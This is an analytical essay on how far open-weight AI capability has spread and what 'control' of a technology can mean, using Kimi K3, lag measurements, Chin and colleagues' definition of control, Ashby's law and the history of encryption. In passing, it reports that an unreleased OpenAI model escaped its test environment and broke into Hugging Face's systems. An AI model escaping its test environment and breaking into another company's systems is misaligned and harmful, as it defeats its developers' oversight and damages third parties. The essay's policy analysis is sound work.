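# What control can mean when many actors have powerful AI

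## What does it mean for AI capability to be everywhere, and how close is that?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from large amounts of data to write text and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies keep the strongest models on their own machines, where they can monitor how customers use them, refuse requests and close accounts. Other developers, the leading ones mostly Chinese, publish models that are not far behind, which anyone can download. Much of AI policy assumes that somebody can decide who gets a dangerous capability. That assumption weakens as more people hold the capability without needing permission, and if anyone can have it, it is unclear what is left to control.

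How close AI capability is to being everywhere depends a good deal on what it means to "have" it. A student who asks a chatbot questions has it in some sense, as does a company that runs its own copy of a model or a laboratory that could train a rival one. The abilities to use, run and train models have spread at very different speeds.

### What spreads when a model spreads

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a fairly short program combines with the user's input to produce an output. To train a model, the developer repeatedly runs vast amounts of data through the program and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Using the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference require compute, the processing power of specialised chips. The largest training runs occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, while a few chips can produce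 a single answer in seconds. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that alters a finished model, for instance to improve its legal drafting or to stop it declining certain requests.

Anyone with a model's weights file and enough hardware can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps this file private, and customers can use the model only through the provider's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

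Diffusion, the spread of a capability to more actors, can happen at four levels. Querying means sending requests to a model on somebody else's machines, which takes little more than an account. Running means operating one's own copy, which takes the weights and enough hardware, owned or rented. Modifying means changing how the copy behaves, usually by fine-tuning, which also takes some data, skill and extra compute. Building means training a new model of equal strength.

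A technology can be widely available at one level and scarce at another. For example, anyone with an internet connection can query a popular hosted chatbot, but only one company can run or modify it. An online essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, similarly separated the concentration of AI development from that of the services that offer AI to customers and that of control over what the systems do. It argued that each can vary without the others, and that control over use looked fairly dispersed even though a few firms led development. A commenter objected that the three are linked, since whoever owns the models and the machines can cut everyone else off. The author replied that Amazon could in principle take back the servers it rents out, but it depends on the revenue.

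Both have a point, because commercial dependence keeps access open in ordinary times but guarantees nothing in a conflict or when a provider decides that a whole class of request is too risky. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ran into the second problem in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Hugging Face could query the strongest models like any other customer, but Rogin and Frankel reported in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that it could not use commercial hosted models for its defence, because their safeguards blocked security work. Its staff needed a model they could run themselves, so they used an open-weight model of Chinese origin on their own infrastructure.

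### Kimi K3: free to download, hard to run

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a composite of benchmarks, placed Kimi K3 within three points of the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and found that it cost roughly a third as much per task.

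Anyone may download the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but running the model takes far more memory than a single consumer graphics card has. *Kimi K3*, the technical summary that accompanies the weights, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about 4 bits each. The weights therefore take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the model needs additional working memory for a conversation. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 44 of them.

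Kimi K3's design saves a great deal of computation but very little memory. The model divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and activates only 16 of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). About 104 billion parameters are active at any one time, but the whole file has to stay available because the next token may need different experts. Even the active parameters take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits, more than the card can hold. An owner can keep the parameters that don't fit on the card in ordinary memory or on disk and load them piece by piece, but the model then becomes very slow.

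In practice the buyer needs a data-centre machine, and the model's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites earlier Reuters reporting that most users are unlikely to host the model themselves because the hardware costs too much. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November, has the same number of parameters. The Chinese technology site ITHome, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, likewise considered it almost impossible to run on a single consumer machine. Far fewer people can run these models than can download them, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent a server, so the models are still available to far more people than could have built them.

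Licensing is a smaller obstacle than the memory needed to run a model. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence of Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. A firm that sells access to it and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. These terms matter to companies with revenue at stake but create no technical barrier for anyone else.

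Smaller open-weight models fit on a home computer but are less capable. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits, well within the memory of a good graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading hosted model.

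### The frontier and a fixed capability

People who ask how fast AI is spreading may be asking about the frontier or about a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the most capable models can do at a given date, so it moves. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, that more models reach over time.

Kimi K3 fell behind the frontier while its absolute capabilities stayed the same. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the model ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. A person with a copy could still use all the capabilities it had in July, and any that were dangerous then were still dangerous.

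Training a frontier model takes increasing amounts of computation, while reaching a fixed level of capability takes less and less. Both trends appear in data from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. It estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each model and scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and scores about 126. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 24 times as many, though Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of GPT-4's total, and scores about 146.

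Frontier models get more expensive to develop because companies spend what they must to outdo each other, and they make the cheapest improvements first. Developers who later match a given level of capability spend less because chips and training methods have improved and they can learn from existing models. Better training methods also weaken rules that use training compute to identify dangerous models. One way to learn from existing models is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of this in September 2026, The Korea Times reported; several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the accusation is largely true, part of the fall in cost depends on other companies having already paid to develop frontier models, and the fall would slow if those companies found ways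 to protect their models' outputs.

Prices for using models follow the same pattern. At the frontier, Anthropic charged twice as much per token for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as for its predecessor, for a gain of 5.7 percent on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The cleanest comparison for a fixed level of ability comes from AISI, which took the cybersecurity tasks that two models of similar strength both solved every time and compared the cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from about five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference was much smaller for AISI's second pair of models, with Claude Opus 4.6 costing $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, costing $6.12.

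The 45-fold figure is best read as the upper end of a range. Tasks that both models always solve are fairly easy, and the saving may shrink on tasks where the cheaper model needs several attempts. AISI also used advertised prices, which reflect each company's profit margin or its willingness to sell at a loss. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence described China's AI market as caught in a price war and possibly unprofitable until 2030. Someone who runs a private copy pays for chips and electricity and doesn't benefit from below-cost prices.

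Even so, some worrying abilities cost little to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, which was not a frontier model. Using Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### How far behind open models are

The usual measure of lag is how long ago hosted models reached the level that open-weight models have now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it as D minus T, where D is the date of an open model and T is the date a proprietary model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points above both on the same scale. Because this lag only dates a level of capability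 that has already spread, it cannot be used to predict when open models will reach today's frontier.

| Measured by | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average of leading open-weight models | about 3 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* | April 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
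| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's counterpart to AISI.

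Epoch AI's four-month lag is an average, and it is less exact than it sounds because the individual scores behind it are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the high end is above that of GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Kimi K2.6.

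AISI tested cybersecurity skills in two ways. First, it gave the models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to problems for experts. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the network as Claude Opus 4.5 had, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the separate tasks, did worse on the network than a second-tier hosted model seven months older. The ability to carry out long sequences of actions has therefore spread more slowly than the individual skills. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance,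 so its figures may slightly exaggerate the lag. Through most of 2025 AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so by its own method the gap had narrowed by the 2026 test.

Other comparisons give larger gaps, partly because of what they test. Developers can tune models, deliberately or not, to benchmarks whose questions are public. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also cautioned that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often reach Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may serve them in a degraded form. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest hosted models on cybersecurity, in the same month that the model came within three points of the top of a general index.

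Scores on such an index can't be compared across versions. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, and its improved successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 46 in October because Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index. The new version bases 60 percent of the score on tests with private questions or hidden answers, and it adds harder practical tasks. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the change widened the gap between the best open model and the leader from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its weights were still private at the time. The best score among models that people could already download was 32, and it rose to 46 when Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights a week later.

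Reports in late November said the lag was growing again. Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, whereas Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models was three to six months. Tom's Hardware gave two causes. The American government had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. American laboratories had also made their models harder to distil. Both causes are plausible and the reporting is recent, but nine months is a projection that no measurement has yet confirmed. Tom's Hardware also acknowledged that some of the apparent slide comes from the rebuilt index. However, Mint reported in October that the gap between leading Chinese and American models on one benchmark, LiveBench, was 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May.

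The measurements since spring support a lag of roughly four to eight months. The lag is longer for cybersecurity than for general benchmarks, and it is probably no longer shrinking. Policy analysts care about it because defenders can use the time to prepare. Helen Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer.

### Who is using open-weight models

Rogin and Frankel reported that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for close to 60 percent of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter in August 2026, almost three times their share in January. OpenRouter sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose, and its customers shop around on price. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and private copies of models, which outsiders can't count. It also leaves out American open-weight models.

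More importantly, traffic through a routing service consists of queries to models that someone else hosts. A developer who sends a request to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter depends on a host who could refuse it, just as a customer of OpenAI does. But an open-weight model can have many hosts, and if one refuses, another may accept. The number is therefore good evidence that open models have become an everyday commercial product, but we can't infer much from it about how many people run their own.

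### What has not spread

Very few companies train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one eighty-fifth of the speculative figure for Grok 4. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that cheap electricity and a large pool of engineers cannot make up for it. China's own chips are still far weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200 and runs at 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) at 4-bit precision, against the R200's 50 for inference. If a country with China's resources struggles to assemble enough of this hardware, a small group has no realistic prospect of getting it.

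Research staff are also scarce. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Anyone who downloads a published model gets the results of such researchers' work, but not the ability to produce the next model.

Downloading a model also doesn't supply the skills and materials needed outside AI. A model can explain how to culture a microbe, but someone still needs a laboratory, supplies and practical skill to do it. This limit is weaker for computer attacks, because the model's output can itself be the tool. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them is weaker evidence of capability than success against a well-guarded company would be.

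### How far "everywhere" is true

AI capability is already nearly everywhere in the sense that people almost anywhere can query very capable models for a few dollars per million tokens. They still need an account, a way to pay and a provider willing to answer. These requirements are real limits on access to hosted frontier models, but only slight ones for open-weight models that several companies host.

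How many people can run a model depends on its size. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, any ability that worries people today could be on home computers in about a year, though the small models' low scores in November are a reason for doubt. Many organisations, but few private individuals, can already run the strongest open-weight models, which need a data-centre server. Almost as many can modify models as can run them, because the same file can be used for both, though the number is somewhat smaller for the largest models because modifying them takes more compute and skill.

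Perhaps ten companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can train a model at the frontier or within a year of it, and the rising cost of frontier training makes it harder for others to join them. But their small number protects against the spread of any given capability only until one of them publishes the weights of a model that has it.

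## What can it mean to control a technology?

On the day Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, Moonshot AI controlled who could use it, because nobody outside the company could yet download the weights. By August the company had lost that control, because anyone with a suitable server could run a copy without asking. Moonshot still controlled who could use the model through its own service, where it could close accounts.

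A claim that somebody controls a technology is incomplete unless it specifies the controller, the object, the goal, how reliable the control is and how long it lasts. In the version that stayed true, Moonshot controls its own service, with the goal of keeping banned customers out. It succeeds most of the time, though a banned customer may come back under another name, and its control lasts as long as it runs the service. In the false version, the object is every copy of the weights and the goal is to keep all of them away from criminals indefinitely. Two people can agree on every fact about Kimi K3 and still disagree about whether it is under control because they have specified these five things differently.

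"Control" has a different meaning in "AI control", a technical research programme on how to oversee models that their own developers don't trust.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Much of the writing on "loss of control" over AI never explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a preprint by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), proposes a definition for both engineered systems and societies. Under this definition, an actor is in control if it can set goals that it could plausibly attain, and can then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that the actor wants.

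The definition excludes goals that nobody can plausibly attain, such as faster-than-light travel, and goals that a person can't attain reliably, such as winning the lottery without cheating. It also excludes foregone conclusions, such as the sunrise, that come about without any action. An actor who does nothing and gets lucky is not in control either.

This moves attention from what somebody controls to what they want from it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because they can't cook. Control over an AI model likewise matters mostly as a means to something else, such as safe hospitals or a working power grid.

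An actor can control one goal and not another. Chin and colleagues write this as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is the system an actor uses to pursue it, such as a thermostat, a workforce or a set of laws. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is good enough to reach it reliably. An actor controls g if it has at least one system for which the function returns "yes". It may still not control every sub-goal of g. A delivery company can get its parcels to customers on time without controlling how each driver takes a bend. Similarly, a government might be able to keep the power grid running even if it can't decide who has a model that finds software flaws.

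Three of the five blanks (the controller, the goal and the reliability) come from this definition. The object is the part of the world that the controller's system acts on. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the standards for "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, so anyone who claims control has to supply them. The definition doesn't include duration, although they observe that a social system with enough capacity today may not have enough tomorrow. Anyone who claims to control a technology that spreads within months also has to say for how long.

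### What a controller needs

Chin and colleagues argue that an actor is in control only if it can set and change its goals, has a working loop of observation and action, has enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs its plans, and relies on people and systems that pursue compatible goals.

Being able to change lower-level goals matters because they go out of date. Suppose a regulator wants to catch dangerous models and decides to inspect every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers need less and less computation to reach a given ability, so a regulator that can't lower the threshold will keep meeting its inspection target while missing more and more dangerous models.

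The loop consists of repeated sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off and then measures again. Similarly, the provider of a hosted model monitors requests, judges which ones break its rules, refuses them or closes the account, and watches whether the customer tries again. When other people run their own copies of a model, its developer can no longer sense or intervene. The deciding step can fail too. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which says that a controller needs a good model of what it is trying to control. A provider that closes an account without considering that the customer can move to another host may achieve very little.

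Capacity includes both strength and speed. A heater that is too weak can't keep a room warm in a blizzard, and neither can a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. For example, the owner of a strong heater may have set it never to run at full power. Similarly, if a government has the legal authority to shut down a data centre but is unwilling to use it because hospitals and banks depend on the same machines, that authority adds little to its control.

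The condition on compatible goals applies whenever a controller works through other people. The delivery company can't steer every van, so it sets routes and pays a bonus for punctuality. It needs its drivers to share only those of its aims that affect the deliveries. Giving drivers more freedom helps them cope with a closed road, but it also makes it easier for them to pursue their own aims. A government that relies on AI companies to police their customers faces the same difficulty, since a company that loses revenue with every refusal has a reason to refuse less often.

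### How much capacity is enough

The capacity condition comes from the law of requisite variety, published in 1956 by Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in. The law sets a minimum on how many different responses a controller needs.

Suppose a company faces four kinds of computer attack and its security team has two possible responses. The team sees which attack is under way and then picks a response. The table gives the days of work the company loses in each case.

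| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attack 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack 4 | 3 | 1 |

The team does best if it uses response A against attacks 1 and 2 and response B against attacks 3 and 4. The company then loses 0, 1, 0 and 1 days. No strategy brings all four losses to zero, because each response fully prevents the loss from only one attack. To lose no time whichever attack comes, the team needs at least four responses.

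By the same reasoning, if no result appears twice in a column, each result can cover at most one attack per response. So with r attacks and c responses, the team can't reduce the number of different results below r/c, which here is 4/2 = 2.

Engineers usually count variety in logarithms, so that division becomes subtraction. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on Ashby's result, gives the rule in this form:

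V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the results, V(D) the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) the variety of the responses. K is buffering, which is protection that works whatever the controller does. In the example, the four attacks have a variety of 2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 4) and the two responses have a variety of 1 bit. Without buffering, the results have a variety of at least 1 bit, which means at least two different outcomes.

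Now suppose the company keeps backups that save one day of work after any attack. With the same two responses, the losses fall to 0, 0, 0 and 0. Each column now contains two zeros, so K is 1 bit and the minimum becomes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits, a single outcome. The backups reduce the minimum as much as two extra responses would, although they neither identify the attack nor stop it.

The law concerns how many kinds of disturbance a controller faces, so the number of people who have a capability doesn't settle how hard control will be. If a thousand customers send a hosted model the same forbidden request, one filter may deal with all of them. Volume still matters, as Chin and colleagues note, because a controller can meet a disturbance it understands too often to keep up. But people who can modify a model can produce behaviour that its developer never planned for, which adds new kinds of disturbance.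 Control is therefore harder when the ability to modify a model spreads than when the ability to query it does.

Outside a worked example, nobody has a complete list of the threats that make up the rows. The law also sets only a minimum number of responses, so a controller with enough of them may still choose the wrong one. Nor does the law prove that a world with many capable actors can't be controlled, because real responses often work against many threats. A company that disconnects a server stops nearly every remote attack on it, but can't use the server in the meantime.

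### Three aims and four objects

In debates about AI, people who want "control" usually have one of three goals. Some want to prevent access, keeping a capability away from unauthorised actors. Some want to direct use, so that those who have the capability use it within rules. Others want to limit harm, keeping the total below a set level whoever has the capability.

These aims can succeed or fail separately. When the unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, prevention of access had held, because no outsider had obtained the model. Direction of use had failed, because the model went beyond the test its developer had set. If a developer publishes a model's weights, prevention of access has failed for that model, but most people who download it may use it lawfully and the harm may stay small.

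Prevention and direction are usually sub-goals of limiting harm. Few people care who has a model for its own sake, apart from companies that sell access and governments that want a lead over rivals. But people tend to start treating a sub-goal as the goal itself. An agency that stops chip exports can measure its success by counting the chips it stops, and may keep doing so long after the dangerous capability has become available by another route.

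A controller can pursue each aim by acting on the developers who train models, the deployments through which people use them, the compute needed for training and inference, or the models' outputs. The table gives one possible measure for each combination of aim and target.

| Object | Prevention of access | Direction of use | Limitation of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Forbid the release of certain weights | Require safety tests before release | Make developers warn software makers about flaws their models find |
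| Deployments | Admit only vetted customers | Refuse requests that break the rules | Cap the number of requests per account |
| Compute | Deny chips to certain buyers | Make data centres check what customers run | Cut off servers that are taking part in an attack |
| Outputs | Restrict bulk collection of outputs, to hinder distillation | Require labels on AI-made video | Block a malicious program before it reaches its target |

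Controlling the same object can serve different aims, so "compute control" could mean an export ban or an emergency power to switch off servers. A controller might have one and not the other. Some measures that limit harm act on none of the four objects. Backups and software updates, for example, protect the target of an attack and work the same way whether or not the attacker used AI.

### Command, responsibility and influence

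Other accounts of control are narrower than that of Chin and colleagues, and their limits show up when many actors have the same capability.

In armed forces and companies, control usually means command over subordinates. Chin and colleagues cite Gordon Niven's military definition of control as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. They also cite a management textbook by Robert Anthony and Vijay Govindarajan, which describes control as the process by which managers make sure that their staff carry out the intended strategy. Command concerns who may give orders to whom, and it fits a government's relation to a company that needs its licence. It fits badly where millions of people can download a file, since most of them are nobody's subordinates and many live under other governments.

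Authority is also different from success. A ministry may have the legal right to order every owner of a model to delete it, but no way to find the owners. The ministry has control over all of them on the command view, but on Chin and colleagues' view it has no control over deletion, because it can't reliably achieve that goal. Their view is more useful for predicting what will happen.

Meaningful human control is a concept from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes its purpose as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what an artificial system does. The best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), starts from the point that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever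 a light comes on is in the loop but may not know what the button does.

They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, and to be disposed to behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly in its test pictures by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and to see that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

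Open-weight models can easily fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires. The developer of an open-weight model and a business that downloads it could be in the same position.

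But a system can meet both conditions and still do great harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons the system must track, and they accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. A criminal who modifies a model, understands it well and directs it at a hospital's computers has meaningful control in the same sense. Ten thousand people could each have such control over their own copies without anyone controlling the total effect. Meaningful human control is a standard for the relation between people and a particular system, so meeting it doesn't show that a society with many such systems can reach its own goals.

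Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec (2025) doubt that anyone can control a society. As Chin and colleagues report their argument, social systems such as politics and public debate continually reproduce themselves according to their own logic. Outsiders can disturb such a system, but that logic determines how it responds, so nobody can set it the way an engineer sets a machine. Watson and Brezovec call control a fantasy and instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways it can absorb.

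Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks very much like indirect control, since the delivery company also observes its drivers, shapes their conditions and leaves the driving to them. They think the disagreement is partly about framing, with one side stressing the limits of outside influence and the other stressing the influence that remains. They add that without a word for control, nobody could distinguish a situation an actor can steer from one it can't.

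The reply refutes the claim that control never exists, but not the sceptics' point that perturbations have unreliable results. That point matters because Chin and colleagues' own definition requires an actor to achieve its goals reliably. Whether an intervention gets the intended result often enough is an empirical question that has to be settled case by case. American officials can't instruct a Chinese laboratory, but they can make chips harder for it to rent, and Tom's Hardware named this as one reason why Chinese models might be falling further behind. If such measures keep producing the intended delay, they amount to control over the delay. If laboratories find ways around them and the results become erratic, Watson and Brezovec's description fits better.

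### When a good outcome is not control

One could object that this definition is too broad. If control includes influence through incentives, tolerates failure in some cases and may aim only to limit harm, then perhaps any outcome that people can live with counts as control.

Parts of Chin and colleagues' account do make this easy. Chin and colleagues allow observers to infer an actor's goals from its behaviour, but an observer could always conclude that the actor wanted whatever it got. They count the ability to reset goals as part of control, but an actor that resets its goal after every failure will never appear to fail. They also suggest that Google DeepMind can count as in control of its aim of building artificial general intelligence because it is making meaningful progress, though they accept that success is not certain. Progress toward a goal is a weaker standard than reliably achieving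 it.

The definition needs firmer conditions to meet the objection. The controller should state the goal and the required reliability before the outcome is known. The goal should be specific enough that the controller can fail to meet it, such as "fewer than ten hospitals a year lose their computer systems to AI-assisted attacks", because a goal like "an acceptable level of harm" can be stretched to fit any outcome. The goal must also be demanding enough that it would probably not be met anyway, which is how the foregone-conclusion rule excludes trivial targets. Finally, the result must depend on what the controller does. One test is whether the controller could have obtained a different result by choosing a different goal. Someone with a working heating system controls the room's temperature because they can choose 18 degrees or 21, while someone who has no heater but likes the current temperature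 does not control it.

Under these conditions, limiting harm can count as control, much as public health agencies speak of disease control while a disease still circulates. Control in this sense can still be bad, since a government could reliably achieve an oppressive goal.

It is harder to establish whether an actor's measures caused a good result, particularly for rare disasters. Suppose that without any controls there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack each year. The chance of five years without an attack is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so a government that did nothing would more likely than not have a perfect five-year record. For harms that are both rare and severe, a record of good outcomes is therefore weak evidence of control, and it is better to examine how the control is supposed to work.

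### Four tests

Four practical questions follow from these conditions: can the controller see, can it intervene, what is its coverage and how long does it last?

The control loop consists of seeing, deciding and intervening. A controller that can see but not intervene is only an observer, such as a researcher who finds a dangerous modified model on a download site but has no way to remove the copies people already have. Without the ability to see, a controller has to act on everybody or at random. The deciding step depends more on the controller's competence than on how far the technology has spread.

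Coverage is the share of the relevant actors or acts that a control reaches, so it depends on what is counted. A rule might bind every company that hosts a model commercially but miss every private copy, in which case its coverage is complete if we count commercial hosts and partial if we count all copies. The people outside a rule are also unlikely to be a random sample, because those with harmful plans have the most reason to avoid it. A control that reaches 95 percent of users may therefore stop much less than 95 percent of the harm. Coverage also depends on compatible goals, since a company that signs a rule but doesn't enforce it adds nothing to the real coverage.

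The coverage a control needs depends on its goal. If harm consists of many small frauds, a control that misses a few may still keep the total low. If a single act could cause a disaster, the required reliability rises with the number of actors. Suppose each holder of a capability has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of evading control and causing a disaster, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1 percent. With a thousand holders, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To bring it back to 1 percent, the controller would have to cut the risk from each holder to about one in a hundred thousand. The independence assumption is crude, but the calculation shows why a control that works well for a few companies may be far too weak for a large population.

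How long a control lasts depends on what would end it. A provider can ban certain requests for as long as it runs its service, but the ban stops keeping the capability scarce once people can download an equally capable model. According to recent measurements, that happens roughly four to eight months after the capability first appears in a frontier model. Recall, the ability to withdraw a capability after release, matters for the same reason, and a developer gives it up by publishing the model's weights.

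A few months of control may be enough if the goal is to give software makers time to find and repair the flaws that a capability would expose, but not if the goal is to keep that capability away from criminals for good.

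## What happened to control when earlier technologies spread?

As strong encryption, nuclear weapons and commercial spyware spread, governments first tried to prevent access to them, and record companies did the same with file-sharing. How much control they kept depended mostly on whether users still needed something that someone else could withhold.

### Strong encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the work. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. For mass-market software, a licence was usually easy to get only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke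 one in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. At that speed a 128-bit key would have taken more than 10²³ years.

The export rules applied to developers and were meant to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people with ordinary computers encrypt their email. Others posted it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, but even a conviction would not have removed the copies. The rules also exempted printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters exported a later version's source code (the text that programmers write) on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

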